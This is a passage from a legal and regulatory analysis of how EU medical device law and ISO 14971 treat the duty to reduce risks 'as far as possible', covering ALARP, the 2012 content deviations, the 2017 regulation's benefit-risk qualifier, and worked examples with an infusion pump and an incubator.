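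Under this approach, a maker lists a device's hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each possible harm, and places the result on a chart. An example by van Vroonhoven has five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and four of severity, from minor to fatal. The combinations fall into three zones: unacceptable, worth investigating for further reduction, and negligible. The maker sets the boundaries between them. Before 2010, makers commonly took no further action on risks that scored as negligible. For the middle zone, an annex to the standard ISO 14971 offered the ALARP concept, which brought the British formula into device practice.

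Suppose a bedside monitor has a plastic edge that might, very rarely, scratch a finger. The maker scores the risk as minor and improbable and only records it, even if rounding the edge would cost almost nothing. Section 2, read literally, requires the maker to round the edge. So does ALARP, which the British nuclear regulator applies even in the lowest band of risk. Makers' practice for low-scoring risks was therefore laxer than either formula. It was closer to the Commission's 1991 draft, which required only an acceptable level of risk, than to the law.

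The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group later tried to reconcile the two by assuming that "risk" in the directives means what ISO 14971 calls "unacceptable risk". The duty to reduce risks as far as possible would then not apply to risks with low scores. But section 1 requires a device's risks to be acceptable, so under this assumption it would require unacceptable risks to be acceptable. The group made a stronger point when it noted that the standard was widely accepted, including by the authorities who enforced the directives. A regular review of ISO 14971 ended in October 2010 with a broad majority in favour of keeping it unchanged. The Commission lodged a formal objection the following month.

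## The Commission's 2010 objection and the 2012 edition of ISO 14971

The Commission's objection of November 2010 led to a new European edition of the standard, EN ISO 14971:2012. CEN, the European standards body, kept every requirement but rewrote the annexes that compare the standard with EU law. The annexes list seven points on which a manufacturer could follow the standard and still fall short of the device directives. One point rules out ALARP "with regard to economic considerations". Notified bodies and manufacturers contested this reading in a joint paper in 2014. They had the better argument about cost, but the Commission was right that the standard let manufacturers ignore small risks that the law required them to reduce.

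### What the 2007 standard required

ISO 14971:2007 sets out a procedure and leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) reproduces the text unaltered as a national standard. Top management sets a policy on acceptable risk, and the manufacturer turns it into criteria for each device and compares the estimated risks with them. If a risk meets the criteria, the manufacturer can skip the clauses on risk control. If not, it must use "one or more" of three options, in order of priority: safe design, protective measures and information for safety. The manufacturer has to show that the medical benefits outweigh the risk only if the risk still doesn't meet the criteria and further control "is not practicable".

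The committee that wrote the standard thought that a universal limit on acceptable risk would be meaningless for such varied devices, and that acceptability should depend on local laws and values. It therefore required manufacturers to base their criteria for acceptable risk on the applicable regulations. In principle, a manufacturer selling in the EU already had to take "as far as possible" into account.

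ALARP appears in Annex D.8, which is informative, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. Under it, a manufacturer need not look for ways to reduce a risk that is negligible, like the everyday risks people tolerate. Risks above that level but within the manufacturer's upper limit are acceptable once they are at the lowest practicable level, "taking into account the costs of any further reduction".

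The annex divides practicability into two parts. Technical practicability is the ability to reduce a risk regardless of cost. A measure may not be technically practicable if, for instance, it adds alarms that would confuse the user, or lowers the power of an electrosurgical unit until it no longer works. A measure is economically practicable if it would not make the device "an unsound economic proposition". The annex's example of a measure that may fail this test is duplicating every critical component in a defibrillator. It also warns manufacturers not to use economic practicability to justify "unnecessary risk", and advises them to reduce risks near the upper limit even at considerable cost.

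This version of ALARP is weaker than the British one. Annex D.8 does not mention gross disproportion. Its test is whether the product would still make commercial sense, which is close to the question of affordability that British nuclear inspectors refuse to consider. It also exempts negligible risks, to which the British duty still applies. The annex is optional, but the binding clauses on risk control also let a manufacturer weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefits when further reduction is not "practicable". An economic reading of that word could therefore affect the requirements themselves.

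### From objection to new edition

The objection covered eleven standards for devices and diagnostics. According to RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards*, the Commission wanted the standards changed and, failing that, wanted companies to stop citing them in their technical documentation. The threat was credible. The European Commission's *The Operation of Directive 98/34/EC in 2009 and 2010* (2011) reports that four of the seven decisions on formal objections in those two years restricted or withdrew the presumption of conformity.

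The international committee responsible for ISO 14971 defended the standard and asked the Commission to use less damaging tools in future, according to RAJ Devices' *Key standards committee takes on European Commission objections to EN/ISO 14971*. However, *The ‘New Approach’* (Vaughan, 2011), a comment by a standards consultant for a British trade association, described some manufacturers as almost completely indifferent to whether standards were harmonised. These firms used standards to generate safety data and then checked the results against the essential requirements themselves. Vaughan expected more discrepancies because committees increasingly wrote standards for a world market and EU law was not their main concern.

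The Commission did not withdraw the presumption. Its only decision on formal objections in 2011 and 2012 concerned fireworks, according to the European Commission's *The Operation of Directive 98/34/EC from 2011 to 2013* (2015). Instead, CEN published the new edition in July 2012. The Slovenian version, SIST's *Medical devices* (2012), includes CEN's notice that it approved the international text "without any modification". The changes were in Annexes ZA, ZB and ZC, which cover general devices, active implants and diagnostics. Annex ZA states that complying with the standard alone does not achieve full conformity with any essential requirement.

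The Official Journal of the European Union (2012) cited the new edition on 30 August and ended the presumption of conformity for the previous one the same day. Manufacturers of manual blood pressure meters, whose standard also changed that day, could rely on the older versions until May 2015 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Manufacturers who used ISO 14971 could keep following the same procedure, but it now gave them less legal protection.

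### The seven deviations

Annex ZA compares the standard with Directive 93/42 and lists these content deviations:

| Subject | What the standard allowed | What the directive requires, according to Annex ZA | What a maker had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible risks | Discarding them | Reducing every risk, whatever its size, and weighing it against the device's benefit | Include negligible risks in both steps |
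| 2. Acceptability | Choosing a threshold and leaving risks below it out of the risk-benefit analysis | Reducing all risks as far as possible and weighing them together | Apply no acceptability criteria until after the reduction and weighing |
| 3. ALARP | Considering cost when deciding whether to reduce a risk further | Reducing risks "as far as possible", with no room for economic considerations | Stop using cost as a reason |
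| 4. Risk-benefit analysis | Omitting it if the risks met the maker's criteria | Carrying out an overall analysis in every case | Analyse each risk separately and all risks together |
| 5. Control options | Stopping after one option if the risk had become acceptable | Combining design, protection and information | Apply all three, unless an additional one would not improve safety |
| 6. Safe design | Relying on "inherent safety by design", which the standard does not define | Eliminating or reducing risks as far as possible through safe design and construction | Follow the directive's more precise wording |
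| 7. Information for users | Counting it as a way to reduce risk | Informing users of residual risks, which does not reduce them further | Claim no risk reduction for it |

Annex ZA argues in only three sentences that ALARP "contains an element of economic consideration", that the directive leaves no room for such considerations, and that manufacturers and notified bodies therefore may not apply ALARP with regard to economic considerations. The main obstacle to this reading is the directive's recital on "technical and economical considerations", which Annex ZA does not mention.

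The ban does not cover the technical grounds in Annex D.8. If duplicating the critical components of a portable defibrillator would double its price, the maker can no longer refuse because of the price. It can still refuse if the extra parts would make the defibrillator too heavy for an ambulance crew to carry, or if the circuit that switches between the duplicates would cause more failures than it prevented. In practice, a maker that dislikes the price will look hard for a technical reason to refuse.

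On its own, the ban on economic considerations would have been easy to avoid, because a maker could let cost influence its threshold for acceptable risk. Suppose an infant incubator overheats dangerously once in a million uses, and a second temperature sensor would reduce this to once in ten million. If the maker sets its threshold at one in 100,000, the incubator passes, so the 2007 standard doesn't require the maker to consider the sensor or mention its cost.

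The deviations on negligible risks and acceptability rule this out. The maker must reduce the risk as far as possible before judging whether what remains is acceptable, so it has to fit the sensor unless there is a technical or medical reason not to. Under the deviation on control options, a maker whose redesigned heater already brings the risk within the limit must still add an alarm if that would make the incubator safer. With these three additions, the duty applies to every risk, however small, and cost is never a reason to stop reducing it.

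The deviation on information also affects cost, because a warning is usually the cheapest measure. If makers cannot count warnings as risk reduction, they have less reason to print a label instead of fitting a guard. But the claim that information never reduces risk is plainly untrue, since an instruction to sterilise forceps before use prevents infections. The deviation also fits badly with the one on control options, which requires makers to provide information unless it would not improve safety. If information never reduced risk, that exception would always apply.

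The other two deviations are less important. Section 1 of the directive supports an overall risk-benefit analysis, but Annex ZA's requirement for a separate analysis of every risk has weaker support, because the section it relies on deals only with undesirable side-effects. The complaint about safe design is mostly about wording. The standard's guidance already explains the term as eliminating a hazard, or making harm less likely or less severe, so the main addition is that construction must be safe too.

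Annex ZB, which covers active implants, has a more serious problem. As printed in BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012), the British edition, it states that sections 1 and 6 of Directive 90/385 require makers to reduce all risks as far as possible. The directive contains only duties to reduce particular risks. The annex's entry on ALARP partly reflects this, since it cites only "various Essential Requirements". The drafters seem to have applied their reading of Directive 93/42 to Directive 90/385 as well.

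### The notified bodies' paper

Manufacturers, notified bodies and national authorities interpreted the new annexes differently. To settle on one interpretation, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group set up a working group of 18 people, 12 of them from manufacturers or their trade associations. The working group complained in its consensus paper of October 2014 that, under a strict reading of "as far as possible", a manufacturer cannot tell when it may stop reducing risk and sell the product.

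This is only partly fair. The annexes do let a manufacturer stop when an additional control option would not improve safety, but many options always improve it a little. For example, a manufacturer can nearly always thicken the insulation or add another backup battery, and the annexes give no reason to stop at any particular thickness or number.

The paper proposed its own procedure. The maker first considers whether the device is unlikely to cause death or a serious deterioration in health. If it is unlikely, the risk is acceptable. Otherwise the maker must reduce the risk, and may choose an end-point such as one of these:

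1. The device meets a harmonised standard that specifies state-of-the-art control measures for its type.
2. If there is no such standard, the device meets another recognised national or international standard or publication.
3. If there is none of these either, the maker assesses the best means of reducing the risk and sets criteria from historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art.
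4. Further measures do not improve safety.

The annexes already include the last end-point. The other three compare the device with what the field accepts as good practice, much as British inspectors do. They are sensible stopping points for an auditor because it is far easier to check a device against a published standard than against everything that is possible.

The first question, about death and serious deterioration, is harder to defend. The working group modelled it on the criteria for deciding when to take corrective action on devices already in use. A manufacturer may reasonably leave thousands of devices in hospitals if they cause only minor burns, because recalling them would disrupt treatment, but that does not justify designing the next model with the same fault. Yet the paper's test would accept a risk of frequent minor burns from the start, which restores the kind of threshold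 that the annexes had removed.

On ALARP, the paper required makers to document the criteria for their end-points. It accepted that economic considerations "will always be relevant" to decisions, but insisted that "the safety of the product must not be traded off against business perspectives". These statements are hard to reconcile, because if cost is relevant to whether a maker adopts a safety measure, it can only count against the measure. The paper may have meant that makers can consider whether patients could afford the device, but not their own profits. That would fit its concern about access to treatment, but it did not say so, and a maker can easily present concern for profits as concern for affordability.

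The paper conceded some of the other deviations and opposed the rest. It accepted that every device needs an overall risk-benefit analysis, but called for separate analyses only for risks that failed the maker's criteria and could not be reduced further. It asked makers only to record negligible risks in the file, not to reduce them, and it let them stop adding control options once a risk was acceptable. It also distinguished, more accurately than the annexes, between instructions that prevent harm, which makers could count as risk reduction, and statements about residual risk, which they could not.

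The Commission never accepted the paper, as a note on its cover states. The paper still told auditors to check, among other things, whether the manufacturer had reduced all risks to an acceptable level "in the sense of this guidance paper". A notified body that followed this advice would have certified devices under a more lenient test than the one in the annexes.

### Who had the better legal argument

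The notified bodies and manufacturers were right that the directive leaves some room for cost. Their paper relied on the recital but overlooked useful evidence that CEN itself had once read the directive the same way. The European foreword in SIST's *Medical devices* (2007) quotes the directive's duty to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible". It then states that manufacturers must interpret "eliminating" or "reducing" risk in light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection", and refers them to Annex D.8. The recital has "minimizing" where the foreword has "eliminating", so CEN tied the recital more closely to the duty than the legislators had. The foreword to the 2012 edition has no such paragraph.

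CEN's opinion does not bind a court, and CEN had an interest in presenting its standard as compatible with the law. But the 2007 foreword makes it hard to argue that "as far as possible" obviously excludes cost, and the Commission needed to explain why it disregarded the recital.

However, the recital does not justify Annex D.8 as written. It allows economic considerations only where they are compatible with a high level of protection, whereas the test in Annex D.8 is whether the device would remain a sound economic proposition. A device that offers poor protection and has a thin profit margin might pass that test and fail the recital's. The Commission therefore had good reason to list ALARP as a deviation, but it described the deviation too broadly. A more accurate entry would have let manufacturers consider cost only once protection was high.

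The Commission's case was stronger on thresholds. The directive's duty to reduce risks has no exception for small ones, and the recital concerns technology and cost, not the size of the risk. A manufacturer that can remove a small risk at almost no cost has no economic reason to leave it in place.

Defenders of the standard could reply that it already required makers to base their criteria on the applicable regulations, so a threshold that conflicted with the directive would also have breached the standard. Annex ZA states only that the standard "seems to imply" that makers are free to choose. But if the standard only refers makers to the law, following it is no evidence that they have reduced risks far enough, and authorities have little reason to presume that they have.

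No court ruled on the dispute. The Commission's reading appeared in annexes labelled informative rather than in a formal decision that a member state could have challenged. Such an annex can only limit the presumption of conformity, not forbid anyone to consider cost. A manufacturer could still have weighed cost and relied on the recital to show that it met the directive, but it would have had to persuade the notified body whose certificate it needed. Most manufacturers probably did not want to have that argument when they could give a technical reason instead.

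## The benefit-risk qualifier in the 2017 Medical Device Regulation

When EU legislators replaced the device directives in 2017, they defined "as far as possible" for the first time. A manufacturer must reduce risks until further reduction would worsen the device's benefit-risk balance. Legislators also left out the old recital on economic considerations, which had provided the best legal argument for weighing cost. On its face, the new text lets a manufacturer skip a measure that would worsen the benefit-risk balance, but not one that is merely expensive. The standards committee then dropped the ALARP guidance from ISO 14971, and the current European edition lists no deviations from the law. The standard now avoids the conflict by leaving each manufacturer to write the legal duty into its own risk policy.

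### The definition and the sections around it

Section 2 of Annex I to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) limits the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" to reductions that a manufacturer can achieve "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". This definition applies wherever the annex uses the phrase "as far as possible", including in its requirements on infection, use error, particles released into the body and interference from magnetic fields.

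The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which covers in vitro diagnostics, contains the same definition. One of its recitals adds that manufacturers should fulfil the duty in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art in medicine. The device regulation has no such recital, but sections 1 and 4 of its annex refer to the state of the art, so the difference probably matters little.

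Section 2 only defines a term. The duties are in the sections around it:

| Section | What the maker must do | How far it must go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a device that performs as intended and is safe | Risks must be acceptable when weighed against the patient's benefits, and compatible with a high level of protection |
| 3 | Run a risk management system throughout the device's life | The maker must revise its control measures if experience after sale shows that this is necessary |
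| 4 | Choose control measures in order: safe design, protection, information | Design must eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible, and the residual risk must be "judged acceptable" |
| 8 | Minimise all known and foreseeable risks and side-effects | What remains must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits of the device in normal use |

Section 4 contains two rules for when manufacturers may stop reducing risk. Its opening sentences require them to make the residual risk acceptable, which alone would let them stop at a threshold, as they did under the 2007 standard. The section then requires them to reduce risks as far as possible through safe design. The natural reading is that both rules apply, because otherwise the definition in section 2 would have almost no effect.

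The section also settles two points on which the Commission's side and the notified bodies had disagreed. First, manufacturers must judge the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk, not just the individual risks that fail their criteria. Second, section 4 lists warnings and training among the ways to control risk, while a separate sentence requires manufacturers to tell users about residual risks. The notified bodies had distinguished between controlling risk through information and disclosing residual risk in 2014, when they disputed the claim in the 2012 annexes that information never reduces risk.

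### What the qualifier excuses

ISO/TR 24971:2020, the guidance report that accompanies ISO 14971, illustrates the benefit-risk qualifier with an electrosurgical unit. The unit cuts tissue and seals blood vessels with a high-frequency current, which can also burn the patient. Lowering the power reduces the risk of burns, but below a certain level the surgeon can no longer operate with the unit, so the manufacturer need not lower the power that far.

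Suppose that in 1,000 operations a unit at full power works 980 times and burns four patients, which is 245 successes per burn. At very low power it works 200 times and burns two patients, which is 100 successes per burn. Lowering the power worsens the ratio, so the definition doesn't require this reduction in risk.

The "ratio" in the definition, however, makes more sense as a clinical judgement about whether patients are better off overall than as arithmetic. If a moderate cut in power changed the results from 980 successes and four burns to 900 successes and three burns, successes per burn would rise from 245 to 300. On an arithmetic reading, the maker would then have to lower the power, even though 80 more operations would fail in order to prevent one burn. Legislators can hardly have meant to require that.

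On either reading, a risk-reduction measure whose only drawback is its cost passes the test. Suppose a sensor that detects badly attached electrodes would reduce the burns from four to one and leave the 980 successes unchanged, but would double the unit's price. The manufacturer has to fit the sensor because the risk falls and the benefit stays the same. Under ALARP, the manufacturer could have argued that doubling the price was grossly disproportionate to preventing three burns.

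The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 accepted both technical and economic reasons for rejecting a risk control measure. The 2017 Regulation's definition allows technical reasons, at least where the measure would impair treatment, but not economic ones.

Two more specific requirements in Annex I follow the same pattern. A maker that wants to use certain carcinogenic or hormone-disrupting substances above a concentration of 0.1% must explain why substitutes or design changes would be inappropriate for maintaining the product's functionality, performance and benefit-risk ratio. The annex does not mention price here. Likewise, a maker that uses animal tissue must apply validated methods to remove or inactivate viruses, unless those methods would damage the tissue so much that the device lost its clinical benefit.

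A maker could argue that price is a medical matter because patients lose the benefit of the unit if the sensor makes it too expensive for their hospital. But section 8 counts only benefits that arise from the device's performance in normal use, and a unit that a hospital hasn't bought is not in use. The definition of benefit in the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, which van Vroonhoven reproduces, helps the maker a little more because it includes a positive impact on public health. A cheap device that many hospitals use might have a larger impact on public health than a safer one that few can afford. This argument stretches the definition, which concerns the effects of using a device, but it is probably the most direct way to bring price into the comparison.

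The qualifier also depends on a medical benefit. The regulation covers some products without a medical purpose, and the European Commission gives contact lenses and liposuction equipment as examples. For these, section 9 limits risk to a maximum acceptable level, consistent with a high level of protection, instead of comparing it with the patient's benefits. A January 2022 draft of the detailed rules, posted by the German trade association Pharma Deutschland (2022), also changes the qualifier, requiring risk reduction as far as possible "without adversely affecting the overall residual risk". On that wording, the maker of a liposuction machine could refuse a measure only if it would create more risk than it removes, and not because of its cost or a poorer cosmetic result.

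### Where the definition came from

The European Commission (2012) included nine specific requirements to reduce risks "as far as possible and appropriate" in its proposal for the regulation, dated 26 September 2012, but did not define "as far as possible". The nine covered leaking substances, stray radiation, software faults and electromagnetic interference, among other things. The duties on infection and electric shock used "as far as possible" without "and appropriate", and the draft used both wordings for use error.

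"Appropriate" is vague enough to allow cost to be considered. The Commission's choice of the word is odd, since CEN had published the annexes that ruled out economic considerations only two months earlier. The drafters may not have been following the dispute over the standard, or may have wanted more flexibility than the annexes allowed.

Legislators later deleted "and appropriate" from several of these requirements, including those on leaking substances and on microbial leakage, but used it in a new one on accidental cuts and needle pricks. They probably wanted a single general definition to replace the qualifier in individual requirements. If so, they substituted a purely medical limit for a word that might have covered cost.

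It is uncertain who proposed the definition. The European Parliament (2013) adopted its amendments to the proposal in October 2013. The Council of the European Union settled its position in October 2015, and the two institutions reached a deal in May 2016 after ten rounds of negotiation. The preamble of the adopted regulation does not explain the definition.

The Council is the more likely source, because its delegations had been working on the concepts involved. Papers for a February 2015 meeting (Council of the European Union, 2015) record that Belgium and Italy had each proposed definitions of "benefit" and "benefit-risk determination". Italy defined benefit as a positive effect on health, shown by valid clinical evidence. Belgium's definition was similar but could also include better patient management or public health. Neither mentioned the price of a device. These proposals are only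 indirect evidence about section 2, but they suggest that the governments negotiating the regulation thought of the comparison as medical.

### The missing recital

The 2017 regulation dropped the recital in Directive 93/42 under which manufacturers were to interpret "reducing" risk in light of "technical and economical considerations". None of the regulation's 101 recitals connects risk reduction with cost. The old recital had resolved an ambiguity in the word "possible", which made it seem more likely that manufacturers could take cost into account. That reading no longer has the recital's support under the regulation.

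A manufacturer could still argue that "as far as possible" allows for economic considerations. The definition is partly circular, since it repeats the phrase and adds a limit, so "possible" could still mean possible for a firm that has to sell the product. Recital 2 refers to taking small and medium-sized enterprises into account, and according to recital 101, the regulation does not go beyond what is necessary. Legislators also rewrote the whole preamble, so they may have dropped the economic recital without intending to change the duty.

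These arguments are not very persuasive. Recital 2 mentions small firms in connection with a well-functioning market, but it gives high standards of safety equal rank as an aim. Recital 101 justifies the regulation as a whole and gives no guidance on any particular duty. Legislators also wrote softer obligations when they wanted them. Manufacturers must source animal tissue from animals under veterinary control "where feasible", and recital 45 asks for the official list of device names to be free of charge "where reasonably practicable". The only limit they stated on risk reduction concerns the balance of benefits and risks.

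So on its face the regulation imposes a duty to reduce risk regardless of cost, and the Commission's reading is much easier to defend now than it was in 2012. It still has less support than Mengozzi had for his reading of the workplace directive. That directive's preamble warned against subordinating safety to economic considerations. The 2017 preamble has no such warning, so the strict reading of the device regulation rests almost entirely on the words of section 2.

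The old recital still has some importance because manufacturers that meet certain conditions can keep selling older devices with certificates issued under the directives until a transitional period ends. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), that period ends on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the device's risk class. Two similar electrosurgical units may therefore be on sale at the same time, with only one of them certified under a text that mentions economic considerations.

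### How the standard was repaired

The third edition of ISO 14971, published in December 2019, no longer contains Annex D, which gave advice on ALARP and economic practicability. The committee moved much of the old edition's guidance to ISO/TR 24971, which is not required for compliance with the standard. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), in which the notified body answers manufacturers' questions, attributes the content deviations of 2012 largely to Annex D.

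The new edition still leaves each maker's top management to set a policy on acceptable risk. The policy has to take account of the regulations that apply, relevant international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. ISO/TR 24971:2020 lists three approaches that a policy can adopt:

1. reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable;
2. reducing risk as low as reasonably achievable, a principle from radiation protection;
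3. reducing risk as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio.

The third policy matches the EU definition almost word for word. A manufacturer can comply fully with ISO 14971 under any of the policies, including ALARP, but must choose the third to sell in the EU. For example, if an infant incubator overheats dangerously once in a million uses, a second temperature sensor might make this ten times rarer. A firm with an ALARP policy may leave the sensor out if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, while a firm with the EU policy must fit it unless there is a technical or medical objection.

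This solved the committee's problem of writing an international standard that works in countries with different laws. The 2007 edition had also referred manufacturers to the applicable regulations, but its Annex D pointed them towards considering cost. Once that annex was gone, the Commission could accept the arrangement.

CEN connected the standard to the new regulations through Amendment A11 of 2021. The amendment added Annex ZA for devices and Annex ZB for diagnostics, which match clauses of the standard with the legal requirements they support. Following those clauses gives a presumption of conformity with the corresponding requirements, within the scope of the standard. The Commission cited the amended standard in the Official Journal in May 2022. According to BSI, the Commission had earlier indicated that it would do so by May 2020.

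The new annexes contain no list of content deviations. Van Vroonhoven predicted this before the third edition came out, because he considered the regulations and the standard to be aligned. He thought it more accurate to say that the legislators had moved towards the standard than the reverse. That is fair for the general process, which section 3 of Annex I describes in much the same steps as ISO 14971. On the stopping rule, however, the guidance report moved towards the regulation by adopting its wording.

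The annexes also drop the sentence that barred makers from applying ALARP with regard to economic considerations, and they contain no other statement about cost. A maker cannot learn from the standard or its annexes whether it may reject a safety measure because of its price, and has to work that out from section 2 of the regulation.

The standard and the regulation also still differ on thresholds. The standard requires further risk control only where a risk fails the manufacturer's criteria, while the regulation requires reduction of every risk. When asked about this mismatch, BSI answered that manufacturers should add control measures until they achieve no further reduction or start to worsen the benefit-risk ratio. But it also said that a manufacturer may not need further measures if it considers a risk "as low as possible" when assessed against its criteria. The two statements are consistent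 only if the criteria require reduction as far as possible.

Van Vroonhoven emphasises that a chart of probability and severity is not enough to serve as the criteria for acceptable risk. Yet where no standard or regulation offers a technical solution, he would let the maker use such a chart to decide when it has reduced a risk "as far as possible". The incubator maker could then class one overheating in a million uses as negligible and stop without considering the second sensor. This is the same practice, under a new name, that the 2012 annexes tried to end. A notified body that applied BSI's stricter rule would reject this approach.

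### The 2025 proposal to revise the regulation

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of both regulations, COM(2025) 1023. It said that several requirements were disproportionate to the actual risks of devices and caused "unnecessarily high costs and burdens". Small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry, and the Commission feared that some would withdraw products or delay new ones. The revision was an obvious opportunity to make cost a factor in the duty to reduce risk, if the Commission had wanted to do so.

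The European Commission's (2025) proposal appears to leave sections 1 to 9 of Annex I unchanged, including the definition of "as far as possible", because its list of changes to that annex begins with section 10.6, on particles that a device may release into the body. The new section 10.6 still requires makers to reduce the risks "as far as possible". The savings the Commission describes come mainly from cheaper and more predictable certification. A maker would spend less on proving that its device is safe enough, but would have no new ground for leaving out an expensive safety measure.

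The Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), shows that governments were still examining the proposal and had not agreed on a common position. Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027. The report also records that governments questioned several new powers for the Commission to amend definitions and annexes, including requirements, through delegated acts, which do not go through the full legislative procedure. Depending on their final scope, these powers could let the Commission change the wording of Annex I without proposing another revision of the regulation.

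## Whether cost is really excluded: an infusion pump worked through

Read literally, the 2017 regulation excludes cost from deciding how far a manufacturer must reduce risk. But manufacturers know what every component costs and are unlikely to ignore it when designing a device. A hypothetical infusion pump, which feeds drugs or fluids into a patient's vein, shows how the strict wording affects spending and injuries. In practice, cost influences the decision mainly through the state of the art, because a field rarely accepts a measure as good practice if its firms could not afford to build it. The regulation lets manufacturers use the state of the art as evidence that they have reduced risk far enough, though probably not as a fixed limit on what they must do. It gives less support to arguments about affordability, and none to a manufacturer that omits a measure because of its price but records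 a different reason.

### Three measures for one pump

All the figures here are made up. A manufacturer sells 10,000 pumps, which together give 100 million infusions before they wear out. One infusion in a million delivers a serious overdose, so 100 patients suffer an injury. The engineers propose three measures, each on top of the one before:

| Measure | Cost | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury avoided | Injuries left |
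|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second flow sensor | €50 a pump, €500,000 in total | 80 | €6,250 | 20 |
| Redundant controller | €2,000 a pump, €20 million in total | 10 | €2 million | 10 |
| Lower maximum flow | No new parts, but the pump becomes useless in emergencies | 5 | None in money | 5 |

To apply ALARP, value each injury at €200,000 and set the disproportion factor at 3. The manufacturer must then take a measure unless it costs more than three times the value of the injuries it prevents:

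- Sensor: 3 × 80 × €200,000 = €48 million, against a cost of €500,000.
- Controller: 3 × 10 × €200,000 = €6 million, against a cost of €20 million.

ALARP therefore requires the sensor but not the controller. It doesn't require the flow limit either, because losing the use of the pump in emergencies is far too great a sacrifice to prevent five injuries.

The EU duty requires both the sensor and the controller. Each reduces the risk and leaves the treatment as good as before, so the benefit-risk qualifier does not justify omitting either. The qualifier excludes the flow limit. Even if only one infusion in 100,000 is an emergency, the limit would prevent five overdoses but leave 1,000 patients without fluid fast enough. If the engineers could make the lower flow a default that a nurse can override, the pump would remain usable in emergencies and the duty would probably require the change.

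On paper, then, the EU duty requires spending €20 million to prevent ten injuries, and the British ALARP duty does not. That difference depends heavily on both the disproportion factor and the price of the controller. The controller costs exactly ten times the value of the injuries it prevents, so ALARP would also require it at a factor of 10, the figure suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry for high risks to the public. The controller would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at up to €200 a pump. ALARP would still require it between €200 and €600, although it would cost more than it is worth. The EU duty demands more than ALARP only above €600.

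The manufacturer also has to test each measure separately. Together, the sensor and controller cost €20.5 million and prevent 90 injuries, a benefit valued at €18 million. The package passes the ALARP test easily, but only because the cheap sensor prevents most of the injuries.

### State of the art as a hidden cost test

The strict duty gives the manufacturer no basis for stopping at one redundant controller. If each additional controller halved the remaining injuries for another €20 million, a second would prevent five injuries at €4 million per injury, and a third would prevent 2.5 on average at €8 million per injury. BSI advises adding controls until they stop reducing risk or start to worsen the benefit-risk ratio. On that advice, the manufacturer would have to keep adding controllers until the extra hardware made the pump unreliable or too heavy to move. A notified body seems unlikely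 to insist on this.

Manufacturers usually stop at the state of the art instead. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, a law article that examines device regulation as a precedent, report that assessors accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible. They credit a training consultant for their understanding of this practice and cite no audit records, but the official guidance is consistent with their account. Under ISO/TR 24971:2020, manufacturers should determine the state of the art from international standards, best practice, accepted research and information about similar devices. One sample criterion is that a device should survive a drop test at least as well as a similar device already on the market.

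This lets cost influence the decision without anyone writing down a figure. If every rival has decided that a redundant controller is too expensive, then similar pumps have one controller, and the manufacturer can show that its pump is just as safe. BSI came close to admitting this when it told manufacturers that a device's cost can affect the evidence about the state of the art. It added that economic practicability should not justify unnecessary risk, but did not explain what a manufacturer should do when that evidence already reflects what the industry was willing to spend. Fraser and Bello y Villarino complain that "state of the art" is vague "to the point of being circular", because it is unclear whether standards have to match the state of the art or determine it.

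Comparing a pump with rival products can even require less than ALARP. Suppose hospitals choose pumps by price and no manufacturer has fitted the €50 sensor. A pump without one would pass the comparison, even though the sensor costs one thirty-second of the value of the injuries it prevents. British inspectors also start from good practice, but only practice that regulators recognise as sufficient, so pointing to what competitors do would not be much of a defence on its own. If a notified body accepts a pump because it matches its rivals, a duty that nominally ignores cost can leave 80 avoidable injuries that a duty weighing cost against risk would prevent.

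The comparison also has advantages. It does not depend on a particular firm's finances, and it changes over time. BSI expects manufacturers to reassess the state of the art throughout a device's life, and warns that a device may fall short if it is more hazardous than the alternatives without a matching increase in benefit. If the price of a redundant controller fell to €300 and most rivals adopted one, the manufacturer would have to adopt one too, even if its own version still cost €2,000.

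The law may not allow a maker to stop there. Sections 1 and 4 of Annex I to the EU device regulation mention the state of the art, but neither provides that a risk has been reduced "as far as possible" once the device matches it. Even the recital in the diagnostics regulation only calls for makers to take the state of the art into account.

The state of the art can therefore help show that a measure is immature, or that experts doubt it works. It is much weaker evidence that a measure is impossible when the manufacturer has already designed and priced it. On the better reading of the text, the pump needs its redundant controller even if no rival has one. But this reading sets no sensible limit on the duty. A court asked to impose the €8 million-per-injury controller would probably look for one, and the state of the art is the most obvious limit in the regulation.

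### Devices that patients cannot get

Manufacturers also argue that an unaffordable device benefits nobody, and the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group used a version of this argument in 2014. The argument deserves serious consideration because an expensive safety measure can cause more injuries than it prevents.

Suppose the controller doubles the pump's price, and some hospitals go back to gravity drips, which nurses adjust by hand. If half of the 100 million infusions move to drips, and drips cause two serious overdoses per million infusions, the drips cause 100 injuries. The remaining pumps, with their controllers, cause five more. The total is 105, compared with 20 if the manufacturer had fitted only the sensor and every hospital had kept its pumps. At these injury rates, the controller does more harm than good once just over 5% of infusions move to drips.

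However, a regulator can hardly check this. The result depends on how many hospitals would switch and what they would use instead, and the manufacturer knows its customers best but has a reason to exaggerate. The manufacturer also sets the price, so far fewer hospitals may switch if it can cover half the cost of the controller from its profit margin.

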